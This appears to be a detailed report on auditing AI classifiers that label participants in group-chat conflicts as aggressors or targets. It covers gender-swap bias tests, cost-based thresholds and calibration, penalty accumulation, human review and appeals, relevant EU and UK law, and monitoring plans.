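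The way a story is told also affects the verdict. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) rewrote 2,939 Reddit conflicts and gave them to four older models, including GPT-4.1. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, while retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3%. Results from first-person posts may therefore not carry over to chat logs, so a test on logs is necessary.

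### A swap test for group logs

The tester starts with complete conversations whose roles people have already agreed on, then makes these changes:

| What changes | Versions of the football chat | What should happen to the roles |
|---|---|---|
| Names and pronouns | Dean or Deanna attacks Carla or Carl, giving four versions | They stay the same |
| Pronouns only | Everyone has a neutral username, and Rosa's messages refer to the target as "her" or "him" | They stay the same |
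| Names within a gender | Dan replaces Dean, and Clara replaces Carla | They stay the same, so any change is noise |
| Speaker order | The attack comes before or after the reply, in each gender version | They follow the labels people gave each order, equally often for men and women |
| Who filed the report | Nobody, the attacker or the target | They stay the same |

The tester has to change the names inside the messages as well as the names beside them. Every version should use "friends" instead of "dykes" in message 6, because Rosa's original sentence wouldn't make sense if she were defending Carl. Rosa's and Milo's genders stay the same. Names also suggest age and ethnicity, so the tester needs several sets.

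This test checks whether the model treats a woman who speaks first the same way as a man who speaks first. Some labels should still change with the order of messages, as in the test of defensive replies.

For the last row, the tester adds a line such as "Reported by Dean" above an unchanged log. A second version can also include Dean's own account, such as his complaint in message 8. That account may help or hurt him. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva added a line in which narrators denied wrongdoing, the models blamed those narrators slightly more often. Both versions should give the model the whole log, since Dean could otherwise report only messages 5 to 8.

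All four gender versions are necessary. Suppose these are the false-aggressor rates for targets' messages (the numbers are invented):

| | Target is a woman | Target is a man |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker is a man | 8% | 14% |
| Attacker is a woman | 12% | 20% |

A tester who only swapped the two genders, as GAMA-Bench does for couples, would see the figure rise from 8% to 20% but couldn't tell whose gender mattered. Both matter in the full four-cell table, where making the target a man adds 6 or 8 points and making the attacker a woman adds 4 or 6. The tester should fill in the same table for aggressors' messages that the classifier missed, because the bias may take the form of leniency towards attackers.

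As in the dialect test, these gaps are evidence of bias only if they are larger than the effect of a neutral change, in this case renaming Carla to Clara. The model's instructions must also stay the same, including where they appear, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system message changed 22.5% of verdicts.

Four gender versions, two speaker orders and three reporting conditions make 24 versions of each conversation. Running each version three times for 200 conversations takes 14,400 classifications, which a program can run without supervision.

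The gender of the parties doesn't change who made a threat, so it shouldn't change the roles a model assigns. It can be a reason to treat a threat as more serious, since the same threat may be more frightening from a man than from a woman. A platform that wants gender to affect severity should label severity separately and still require the roles to stay the same.

The test can't cover conflicts that depend on gender. Sharma and colleagues told GPT-4o to reject any post whose conflict only makes sense with the original genders. If Dean had written that women don't belong on a football pitch, there would be no equivalent message to send to Carl. Sexist abuse therefore needs a separate test set, in which people assign the roles and the tester measures both wrongful blame and missed attacks.

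## Deciding what a role label may trigger

The tests so far measure how often a classifier blames the wrong person, but the harm depends on what the platform does with the label. Carla will never notice if a researcher counts her among the aggressors in a yearly total, but if the platform suspends her, she loses access to her team's chat while Dean stays in it.

### Uses ranked by the harm of a mistake

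| Use of the label | What a mistake does | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|
| Research counts | Distorts a statistic | Error rates for each group, so that researchers can correct the totals |
| Offering help to a likely target | Sends help to an aggressor | A modest probability, and wording that accuses nobody |
| Ordering a review queue | Makes somebody's case wait longer | Scores that rank cases well in every group |
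| Hiding a message | Silences a target or defender | A message that breaks a rule whoever started the conflict |
| A strike | Stays on a person's record and adds to later penalties | A reliable probability above the threshold derived below, based on the whole episode |
| A suspension | Cuts a target off from friends and from the evidence | A person's decision after reading the whole episode |
| A report to a school or parent | Spreads an accusation that nobody can fully take back | The same, plus a danger that the school or parent can reduce |

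This order is a judgment, but users seem to agree with part of it. According to the Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*, people generally see action against an account as more serious than action against a post, and permanent penalties as more serious than temporary ones.

Hiding a message and penalising its author can be separate decisions. Meta's *Counting strikes* explains that the company removes a post that breaks its rules and may then add a strike, depending on the post's severity, context and timing.

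Reports come last because they can cause harm even when the label is right. If the football players were pupils, a report to Rosa's parents that quoted message 6 would reveal that she is a lesbian, even if it correctly labeled her a defender.

### The threshold for acting against a person

Let *p* be the probability that a person is the aggressor, C1 the cost of punishing a non-aggressor, and C2 the cost of missing an aggressor. If the platform acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C1. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *p* × C2. Acting is cheaper when

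(1 − *p*) × C1 < *p* × C2, or *p* > C1 ÷ (C1 + C2).

Elkan (2001) derived the general form of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. If C1 is four times C2, the threshold is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. At a probability of 0.7, the expected loss is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 from punishing the person and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 from leaving them alone, so the platform should not act, even though the person is probably the aggressor.

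The ratio is a value judgment. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) applies the same formula to removing toxic comments but treats a miss as five times as bad as a wrongful removal, which gives a threshold of only 0.167. That threshold may suit hiding a comment, but using it for strikes would punish people who are probably innocent.

Using a single C1 also obscures a difference between roles, because punishing a target is worse than punishing an uninvolved bystander. Suppose missing an aggressor does 1 unit of harm, punishing a bystander does 2 and punishing a target does 6. Two people each have a 75% chance of being the aggressor, so doing nothing has an expected harm of 0.75 in either case. The first has a 20% chance of being the target and a 5% chance of being a bystander, so punishing them has an expected harm of 1.3. The second has those two chances reversed, so punishing them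 has an expected harm of 0.7, slightly less than doing nothing. A platform therefore needs the probability of every role to decide whether to punish someone.

Yadav adds a third option, sending the case to a person at a fixed cost. With C1 at 4, C2 at 1 and a review cost of 0.5, the platform should leave people alone below 0.5, ask a reviewer between 0.5 and 0.875, and act automatically only above 0.875. This assumes the reviewer's decision settles the matter. If a review cost more than 0.8, it would never be worthwhile under this rule.

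Who estimates the costs also matters. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, used a similar rule to decide when to trust a moderation model. They estimated the cost of a mistake from the business a company would lose when errors drove customers away, so wrongly suspending a target would count only as lost revenue.

### Whether a score of 0.8 means 80%

The rule works only if the scores are calibrated, which means that about 80% of the messages scored 0.8 are the aggressor's. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six older general-purpose models on about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful, and found all six overconfident.

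Hu corrected the scores with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each answer by one number fitted on labelled examples. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The fitted number was 2.7 for OLMo 2 7B and 9.0 for Llama 3.1 8B, so a raw score of 0.99 becomes about 0.85 for OLMo and 0.62 for Llama. With a threshold of 0.8, the platform would still act on OLMo's score but not on Llama's. The correction leaves the models' yes-or-no labels unchanged because it never moves a score across their cut-off of 0.5.

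Calibration also varies among newer models, with Yadav finding average errors between 0.05 and 0.19 on 56 comments for 14 recent models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude. The developer should calibrate on conversations with the platform's natural rate of aggression, because by Elkan's formula, a score of 0.9 that is accurate when aggressors write half the messages should fall to 0.32 when they write only 5%.

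Good calibration overall can still hide bad calibration for a group. In this invented example, a classifier gives 1,000 messages a score of 0.85, and C1 is again four times C2:

| Language of the messages | Messages | Really the aggressor's | Cost of acting on all | Cost of acting on none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 900 | 783 (87%) | 117 × 4 = 468 | 783 |
| African American English | 100 | 67 (67%) | 33 × 4 = 132 | 67 |
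| Both | 1,000 | 850 (85%) | 600 | 850 |

For the messages in African American English, acting on the score does twice as much harm as doing nothing, even though the score is exactly right for all the messages together and acting on it looks worthwhile overall.

*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) reports this kind of gap in a small toxicity classifier. The classifier's average calibration error was 0.013 overall, but between 0.039 and 0.144 on comments that mentioned particular identity groups. The test grouped comments by whom they mentioned rather than by who wrote them, so it doesn't show how calibration varies with a speaker's dialect.

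Surana also tried giving rare groups more weight in training. With this change, the classifier ranked comments better, but the share of harmless comments mentioning white people that scored above 0.9 rose from 0.5% to 10.4%. A developer who retrains a model to be fairer therefore has to recheck the very high scores, because those trigger penalties.

To set a separate threshold for each group, the platform would have to know or guess who belongs to it, which raises the same privacy problems as reclaimed slurs did. Separate thresholds may not help much either. In Surana's test, they reduced the extra error rate on comments mentioning white people only from 19.9 to 19.7 percentage points. A safer choice is one threshold high enough for the worst-calibrated group, although the platform will then miss more aggressors.

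High thresholds are also hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of the labels above a threshold are correct, a tester needs to check about 300 of them and find no errors, then do the same for each group. Few developers will have that evidence, which is a strong reason to leave suspensions and reports to people.

### Why a threshold doesn't transfer between vendors

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven moderation systems on about 1.3 million synthetic sentences. The systems were OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services, Google's Perspective API, and four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. Most of the sentences combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a hateful phrase, sometimes followed by a call to exclude or attack the group. The rest were positive or neutral.

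Average scores for identical hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore be far above Perspective's average and well below Mistral's. The gap between systems also depended on the group. OpenAI's moderation service gave hateful sentences about "woke people" an average of 0.417 and the same sentences about Christians 0.814, while Mistral's gave them 0.943 and 0.970.

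Fasching and Lelkes then estimated the score at which each system's answer changed from "not hate speech" to "hate speech". Mistral's moderation service switched at 0.629 and OpenAI's at about 0.40, whatever the group. The language models' boundaries varied by group. Mistral Large switched at around 0.4 for Christians, around 0.5 for Asians and above 0.6 for slurs against Black people. Claude and GPT-4o had estimated boundaries near zero for some slurs, but they may have flagged nearly every such sentence, leaving too few unflagged examples to locate a boundary.

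A system with a fixed threshold can still be unfair because, as Fasching and Lelkes point out, the bias may already be in the scores. A platform that replaced OpenAI's service with Mistral's and kept its old threshold could change both how many messages it acts on and which groups it protects.

The systems' scores also measure different things. The language models rated hate speech from 1 ("no hate speech") to 10 ("extreme"), so a high number indicated severity, not the probability that the label was right. None of the systems assigned roles, and the sentences came from templates without a conversation, so the exact boundaries can't be applied to a role-assigning classifier. But the results still show why a platform needs to recalibrate on its own labelled conversations after every change of vendor or model version, and to check each group before choosing a threshold.

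### How strikes accumulate

Even a modest error rate becomes serious when penalties add up. On AMiCA, an older model mislabelled 23.12% of targets' comments as harassers'. If each of ten defensive replies carries that risk independently, the chance of at least three strikes is one minus the chances of none, one or two:

1 − 0.072 − 0.217 − 0.294 = 0.417, or about 42%.

Independence means that a mistake on one reply doesn't make a mistake on the next more likely. This is unrealistic because a person's replies tend to share a dialect, a style and often the same missing context. The next table shows two ways errors could cluster while the average rate stays at about 23%.

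| How errors fall on targets | At least 3 strikes in 10 replies | At least 7 strikes in 10 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, at the same rate for everyone | 42% | 0.2% |
| Half of targets have a 40% rate, half have 6% | 43% | 2.7% |
| The model always misreads 23% of targets and never the rest | 23% | 23% |

In the second row, the overall chance of three strikes hardly changes, but the chance is 83% for half of the targets and 2% for the other half. In the third row, fewer people reach three strikes, but all who do also reach ten.

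Meta's *Restricting accounts*, updated in November 2024, lists a warning for the first strike on Facebook, limits on particular features for two to six strikes, and a one-day ban on posting for seven. The ban lengthens to 30 days at ten strikes. Meta doesn't base these strikes on role labels, but a platform that added them to a similar penalty system would face the risks in the table.

*How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* (Meta, 2023) reports that the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, welcomed a move to allow more strikes before each penalty. More strikes protect people from occasional mistakes, but they do little for someone whose writing style the model misclassifies every time.

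Allowing only one strike per quarrel isn't enough if any single label can trigger it, because a target who replies often will probably get at least one wrong label. The platform has to make one decision about the whole quarrel.

### Alternatives to naming an aggressor

A classifier can abstain when it is unsure. Bachar and colleagues' model can output "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition" as well as yes or no. If a classifier is given Carla's insult without Dean's abuse, it lacks evidence, and a reviewer should open the earlier messages. If it has the whole exchange but the platform has no rule on how far a reply may go, the policy writers have to decide.

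Abstaining when confidence is low helps only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. When Hu removed the half of the texts on which each model was least confident, Gemma 2 9B's error rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4%, but OLMo's was still 24.7%. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), a test of language models on hate speech, 84% of one model's errors had a stated confidence of at least 0.9.

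Abstention can also protect some groups more than others. Surana's classifier had an overall error rate of 5.35%, which fell to 0.75% when it abstained on the least certain 30% of comments. On the remaining comments that mentioned white people, its error rate was still 11 percentage points higher than on comments that mentioned no group.

A platform can also compare the decisions a system makes on two versions of a message. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) describes a system that sends a case to review if the English and mixed-language versions lead to different actions. A role-assigning classifier could do the same with the matched pairs used in testing. If swapping Dean's and Carla's genders changes who gets the blame, the platform shouldn't act on either answer.

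The system could also show a moderator the two most likely roles, such as "Carla: aggressor 48%, target 45%", with the messages that support each. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) compare two ways of handling an uncertain prediction, which are to hide it from the decision-maker or to show it with a warning. They prefer the warning on legal grounds but are unsure whether it improves decisions, since people often follow a model's advice even when it is wrong.

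Their examples are loans and reoffending, where nobody can yet know the outcome, but a moderator can read what Dean wrote. So there is a good case for hiding the prediction until the moderator has read the episode, and then showing both roles as a check.

The classifier could also label the episode instead of the people, for example "conflict in this chat, starting at message 1". That is enough to put the chat in a review queue without adding anything to anyone's record. But it doesn't identify who needs help, so the platform would have to offer support to everyone involved.

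Finally, the platform can act on messages without naming an aggressor, for example by hiding messages 3 and 5 or slowing the chat down for an hour. Both steps still treat Carla the same way as Dean. If the platform hides her replies and misses his politely worded attacks, the visible chat will favour him. Moderators should therefore keep access to the hidden messages, and the audit should count how often the platform hides messages written by targets and defenders.

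### What caution costs targets

Safeguards that delay action leave some targets exposed. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Oversight Board examined an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that had posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta reviewed the images only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. After her first complaint, Meta removed a different post. It found the threats and banned the account only after her second. The Board upheld the ban but found that the delay had exposed the journalist to "intolerable risk".

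Meta had already restricted the account ten times in the previous year, seven times for 30 days. Those restrictions stopped the account holder from broadcasting live, but not from posting. The Board criticised the lack of any step between the ordinary strike system and a permanent ban. It suggested a read-only mode for a set period (quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*). A temporary penalty like this limits the harm of a mistake and still stops the abuse.

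A formula that weighs false alarms against missed harm can also justify too much caution about flagging messages. Hu used such a formula to compare models at different rates of harmful content. When at most 5% of texts were harmful, OLMo ranked best because it raised few false alarms, even though it missed 54% of the harmful texts. An average over all messages gives little weight to the few people under attack. A platform should therefore set a maximum share of missed attacks as well as a maximum false-aggressor rate.

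When deciding whether to send a case to review, the platform should consider what may happen to the target during the wait. An insult may spoil the target's evening, but a threat or a published home address may put them in physical danger, so the platform should hide such a message at once, whoever sent it and whoever started the quarrel. In less urgent cases, it can let Carla mute Dean or pause messages between them until a moderator has read the chat. If the classifier has confused the two, a short pause harms Carla far less than a strike would.

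## Human review, appeals and monitoring

Sending a doubtful case to a person helps only if that person can reach a different answer from the model's. A moderator who opens messages 5 to 8 of the football chat under the heading "Aggressor: Carla" sees the same misleading extract the model was given, along with the model's answer. A second moderator shown the same screen would probably agree with the first.

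### A review that can overturn a label

The review could run in this order:

1. The reviewer opens the whole episode, from before the first hostile message until after the last one, including anything the platform has hidden.
2. They give each participant a role and mark the messages that support it. They haven't yet seen the model's labels or the account of whoever filed the report.
3. The system saves this answer and then shows the model's. The reviewer may change their mind but has to write down why.
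4. If the answer depends on a dialect, a slur or a community's way of joking, someone who knows it reviews the case too.
5. An appeal goes to a different person, who reads the user's written explanation and judges the episode afresh.

Besides the usual roles, the form needs the answers "unclear", as in the labelling guide, and "mutual", for quarrels in which each side attacked the other and neither was mainly defending itself. Reviewers may choose "mutual" to avoid working out how the fight began, though. Carla's single insult, straight after Dean's abuse, doesn't make the football quarrel mutual. A platform should compare how often each reviewer chooses "mutual".

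Reading whole episodes takes time, so most cases will get one reviewer. *Venire* (Koshy, 2024) describes a model, trained on moderation logs, that predicts which cases moderators are likely to disagree about and sends those to a panel. In a think-aloud study, the system helped moderators resolve difficult cases more confidently, though greater confidence doesn't show that their decisions were more accurate. Predicted disagreement is still a sensible reason to add a second reviewer.

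### Whether reviewers catch a model's mistakes

No available experiment tested whether reviewers would confirm a wrong aggressor label. The closest study tested wrong AI suggestions at the step before review, when users report posts. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, asked 450 people in Germany to go through an invented feed and report two illegal posts under the right provision of German law. A third had no AI help, a third saw one suggested provision with a short reason, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions. For both assisted groups, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

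| | One suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The gap in the first row could be due to chance. If the figures in the first two rows are accurate, the slower format gives more correct answers overall once the AI is wrong in more than about 14% of cases. On AMiCA, 20% of the older model's "harasser" labels were wrong even in a test with most of the ordinary comments removed.

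Wrong suggestions misled people most when they were close to the right answer. This is a problem for role labels, because calling a target who hits back an aggressor is that kind of error. However, the participants were ordinary users choosing legal categories, and moderators with a rulebook may be harder to mislead.

A second experiment used a task closer to judging blame. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave 50 people real disputes between consumers and merchants from a Chinese review site and asked which side was more credible. Half also saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI but that the researchers had compiled from crowd moderators' judgments. Participants who saw no suggestions leaned towards the merchant, the stronger party, when they read a version of a dispute that added a threat, an offer of compensation, technical language, a platform rule or simply more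 text.

The suggestions weakened most of these biases. When the dispute contained a threat, for example, support for the consumer was 12.1 percentage points higher with a suggestion than without. But the bias from citing a platform rule grew, and a new bias appeared in which participants with "AI" help gave more credit to statements that contained a link, although the links led nowhere. One participant assumed that the AI had checked them.

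Neutral verdicts also became rarer in some conditions, falling by 8.5 points when a statement cited a rule. Every suggestion in the experiment took a side, so any system that never proposes "neutral" may have this effect. A moderation tool that always names an aggressor could similarly draw reviewers away from "mutual" and "unclear". Li and colleagues didn't test deliberately wrong suggestions.

Older studies disagree about whether wrong explanations mislead moderators. In *BiasX* (2023), expert-written explanations raised moderators' accuracy by 4.7%, but a model's explanation that presented a subtly toxic statement as harmless misled them. *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (2023) also found that some evaluators misclassified tweets after reading the model's reasons. The main counter-evidence is *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), in which professional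 moderators' accuracy didn't change significantly with explanations, even on hateful posts with wrong explanations. Experience may protect moderators from being misled, but the group was small, so the lack of a significant change doesn't rule out some copying of the model's mistakes.

Outside moderation, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that people reviewing court cases caught most of the AI's mistakes but followed some of them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested showing people a model's two most likely answers. On questions where the model had low confidence, this raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model's answer was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and could have been chance. Showing a reviewer "Carla: aggressor 48%, target 45%" may therefore help least when the model is wrong, which is when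 the reviewer most needs help. This is another reason to collect the reviewer's own answer first.

A platform can measure how often its reviewers copy the model's label. It takes episodes whose roles people have already agreed on, attaches a wrong label to some of them, and mixes them into the ordinary queue without applying real penalties. If reviewers confirm the wrong label in 60 of 200 such cases, and reviewers who never see a label make the same mistake in 24 of 200, the label accounts for about 18 points of the 30% error rate. If the gap stays large when reviewers record an answer before seeing the label, they are changing correct answers to match the model.

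### Who should do the reviewing

People who work carefully and independently can still share a blind spot. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) examined how the make-up of a group of moderators affects whom it protects. They used judgments by 16,221 Americans on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. About five people judged how toxic each comment was and whether it should stay up.

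The predicted chance of choosing to remove the same comment varied by group. It was 33% for women and 30% for men, 39% for Asian and 35% for Black respondents, and 33% for lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents compared with 31% for others.

Chen and Lee then simulated moderation. In each of 2,000 runs, they drew a team of 20 respondents with a chosen demographic mix. For each comment that anyone on the team had rated, the recorded answer of one member who had rated it decided whether it stayed. They measured how well this protected each group by the fall in average toxicity among the remaining comments, using that group's own ratings. They did this for four realistic pools, matched to the US population, people with moderation experience, people without it, and Reddit's moderators.

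| Users | Fall in the toxicity they perceive |
|---|---|
| Women | 17.5% with the US population pool, 12.1% with the Reddit pool |
| Men | 14.9% with the US population pool, 15.0% with the Reddit pool |
| Hispanic users | 26.6% with the US population pool, about 15% with the Reddit pool |
| Black users | 10.6% to 13.5% across the four pools |
| LGB users | 9.3% to 11.4% across the four pools |
| Non-LGB users | 14% to 18% across the four pools |

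Black and LGB users were the least protected even when the moderator pool mirrored the population. LGB users were as well protected as others only when LGB people made up more than about 40% of the moderators. When a majority of five moderators decided each comment, that share rose to roughly 70%, and Black users were as well protected as white users only when about 60% of the moderators were Black.

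The main simulation may exaggerate the pattern because the moderator who decides on a comment is also one of the five or so people who rated its toxicity. If that moderator is Black, the "Black" toxicity score for the comment may be mostly their own rating, and people tend to remove what they find toxic. Unless the calculation excludes those ratings, some of the apparent in-group protection is just moderators acting on their own ratings. This problem should affect the majority-vote version less, because its panels judge many comments their members never rated, and a model estimates their answers. The pattern persisted there, so it probably isn't just an artefact.

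The respondents weren't professional moderators, they saw single comments, and the study measured protection from toxic speech rather than wrongful blame. A team could remove more abuse of Black users and still misread a Black target's reply. For role review, the findings mainly suggest that hiring reviewers in proportion to the population isn't enough, and that majority votes can make the problem worse. If two reviewers call Rosa an aggressor and the only one who knows how lesbians use "dyke" calls her a defender, a majority vote discards the most useful opinion. A better rule is to send such a case to another reviewer with the same knowledge, or record it as unclear.

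The platform should assign reviewers by what they know and check that knowledge with test cases. It shouldn't have to record their race or sexuality. The annotators disagreed over reclaimed slurs, which shows that no single reviewer can speak for a whole community.

### What the law requires

No provision of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) or General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), or of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, expressly requires a platform to tell users that it labelled them the aggressor. Several provisions come close to requiring this when the label leads to a penalty.

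| Provision | Main duty | What the user may learn about the label |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 17 | Give specific reasons for restricting a post or an account, including the facts relied on and any use of automation | Probably its substance, if the platform relied on it |
| DSA, Article 20 | Offer free complaints for at least six months, with decisions by qualified staff and not by automated means alone | A reasoned answer to the complaint |
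| DSA, Article 15 | Publish a yearly report that includes indicators of accuracy and the possible error rate of automated moderation | Nothing about their own case |
| DSA, Article 23 | Suspend, after a warning, users who frequently post manifestly illegal content | The warning, but not necessarily a role |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Limit decisions made solely by automation that have legal or similarly significant effects | A way to get human intervention and contest the decision |
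| GDPR, Article 15 | Give people a copy of their personal data on request | Usually the label itself, if the platform has stored it |
| Online Safety Act, section 21 | Run a complaints procedure that is transparent and easy to use | Nothing specific |

Article 17 applies to restrictions such as removing or demoting a post and suspending an account. If a platform suspended Carla because a classifier labeled her the aggressor, a notice that read only "you broke our rules on harassment" would hardly give her the facts behind the decision. In a useful notice, the platform would cite message 5, say that it treated her as having started the conflict, and disclose that it used a classifier. Carla could then point to message 3 in response. If the label only moved her case up a queue, Article 17 wouldn't apply to that step.

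Article 20 also lets people appeal when a platform doesn't act on their report, so the target of an attack can challenge a decision to leave it up. The clause on automation doesn't guarantee a good review, because a staff member could satisfy it by confirming every label in two seconds. Small companies are generally exempt from Articles 15, 20 and 23.

Article 23 concerns illegal content, and most insults aren't illegal. It requires platforms to consider how many illegal items a user posted, what share of their posts these were, how serious they were and, where possible, what the user intended. A count of "aggressor" labels provides very little of this information.

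Many of these rules may not apply to a private group chat. Articles 20 and 23 apply to online platforms, which spread information to the public, and the DSA's recitals exclude private messaging among a limited number of people. Dean's and Carla's rights under the DSA would therefore depend partly on whether their chat is a closed group or an open channel.

A short mute may not be significant enough to fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, but losing an account used for work is much more likely to be. Adding a human reviewer at the end doesn't always avoid the article. In the December 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score was itself an automated decision where a lender relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a role label that moderators almost always confirm might count as one. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to set out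 when solely automated decisions are allowed, so a platform needs to check the wording in force.

The Online Safety Act covers private group chats in apps. It requires services to let users complain if their posts were taken down, or they were warned or banned, because the service considered their content illegal. Carla's insult probably isn't illegal, so this wouldn't help her much. She might have another ground, because users can also complain if proactive technology led to their content being restricted in a way the terms of service don't provide for. A platform that assigns roles without mentioning it in its terms invites such complaints. The largest services, which the Act calls Category 1, have wider duties covering action under their own rules. A provider should check with the regulator, Ofcom, whether these duties apply to it and from what date.

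### Three posts that Meta restored

In three Oversight Board cases, *Wampum belt*, *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) and *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance*, reviewers saw a harmful phrase and missed what its author was doing with it. None of the cases involved a role label, but each author resembled Rosa, who reclaims a slur in message 6 and quotes abuse in message 7. Meta's *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance* (2025) dates the drag performance case to 23 April 2025.

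| What Meta removed | Who reviewed it | What the Board asked Meta to change |
|---|---|---|
| An Indigenous artist's Facebook post about a woven belt, whose title quoted the phrase "Kill the Indian / Save the Man" to condemn it | Two people in the Asia-Pacific region, both wrongly | Tell users promptly what happened to their post; test whether reviewers do better when they know a decision is contested; measure accuracy on posts that condemn or reclaim hate speech |
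| An Instagram post showing Arabic insults for effeminate men, in order to reclaim them | Five moderators fluent in Arabic, three of them wrongly | Translate the reviewers' guidance; explain how it creates, enforces and audits its lists of slurs |
| A drag performer's Instagram video with a reclaimed slur, used about themselves, in the caption | The decision doesn't identify the reviewers | No new recommendation; the Board encouraged better detection of such posts |

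In the first case, human review failed as a safeguard. One classifier had flagged the belt post with little confidence, and another predicted a large audience, so the system sent it to a reviewer, who wrongly removed it. When the artist appealed, a second reviewer made the same mistake without knowing there had been an appeal. Meta believed that telling reviewers about an appeal would bias them, while the Board wanted Meta to test whether it would make them more careful.

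Meta couldn't explain either error because its moderators didn't record their reasons. Its internal guidance was to lean towards removal when a user's intent was unclear, much as annotators using AMiCA's manual had to choose "harasser". But the user had stated the purpose in the post, and the Board thought a reviewer should have looked more closely after seeing the quotation marks around the title.

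Five moderators who all knew Arabic reviewed the Arabic post, and three of them made the wrong decision. The first left it up, the second removed it, the third restored it on appeal, the fourth removed it after a new report, and the fifth rejected the second appeal. Meta restored the post only because an employee happened to notice the removal and asked for an internal review. Posts in languages or communities that few employees follow are much less likely to get that help.

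In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing Pictures*, Meta declined to translate its guidance, arguing that all its reviewers are fluent in English and that translations would lag behind its fast-changing rules. It did publish explanations of its slur lists, which it audits every year. When context is lacking and no permitted use applies, Meta still leans towards treating a slur as a violation.

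Meta restored the drag performer's post after the Board raised it. By then Meta had measured how accurately it enforced its hate speech policy and given the Board the figures, and the Board counted that recommendation from the belt case as implemented. But the errors continued, and in June 2026 the Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) overturned five more removals, only one of them of a post in English. Meta now lets users add context to an appeal, but at the time of that decision it had not yet shared the accuracy data from its new measurement system. In April, according to Meta's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* (2026), the Board had decided a case about a Brazilian post that used a reclaimed slur for lesbians, as Rosa does.

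The Board chooses its cases, so they don't show how often Meta makes this kind of mistake, but they show that an appeal can repeat an error when the second reviewer works from the same guidance and the first gave no reasons. In *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*, the Oversight Board asked platforms to give detailed reasons, disclose automation, accept written explanations and prioritise human review in edge cases. MediaPost reports that the Board also recommended a dashboard where users could see their violations and the part AI played in moderating their posts. For role labels, such a dashboard should show the episode as well as the offending message.

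### Why appeal rates mislead

A low appeal rate looks reassuring, but many wrongly blamed people never appeal. They may not know about the label, may have little time, or may expect the platform to side against them. In this invented example, a platform acts on 1,000 "aggressor" labels in each of two groups, and reviewers reverse 80% of the wrong ones that reach them:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
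| Wrong labels | 100 | 250 |
| Wrongly labelled people who appeal | 50 | 25 |
| Correctly labelled people who appeal | 50 | 25 |
| Appeals | 100 | 50 |
| Labels reversed | 40 | 20 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 40% | 40% |

Group B has two and a half times as many wrong labels as Group A but half as many appeals and reversals. Appeals succeed at the same rate in both groups, so a dashboard that tracks the success rate would show no difference between them, while one that counts appeals or reversals would wrongly suggest that Group A has the bigger problem.

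The share of appeals that succeed also depends on the reviewers. If they copy the model's decisions, hardly any appeals succeed and the model looks accurate. Appeals from real aggressors also lower the share, and such appeals may be common, since nearly half of the Finnish pupils whom classmates identified as bullies denied bullying anyone. An aggressor whom the model labelled a target has no reason to complain, so that error comes to light only if the real target complains.

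A high success rate for appeals helps correct a moderation system's mistakes only if someone acts on it. Popular Science's *Facebook's automated image removal system is flawed, says Oversight Board* describes how Meta wrongly added a Colombian cartoon about police brutality to a bank of forbidden images, after which its software removed copies across the platform. According to the Board, as quoted in the article, 215 users appealed and "98 percent of those appeals" succeeded, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board.

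### A monitoring plan

The most important check is a random audit of cases that nobody appealed. It has to include people whom the model did not label as aggressors, because auditing only those it did label measures precision but misses every aggressor the model failed to identify.

Suppose a classifier gives roles to 10,000 participants in a month and labels 1,000 of them aggressors. Reviewers who can't see the labels judge 200 people from each part:

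| | Labelled "aggressor" | Given another role |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Audited | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong labels found | 60 (30%) | 10 (5%) |
| Estimated wrong labels in total | 300 | 450 |

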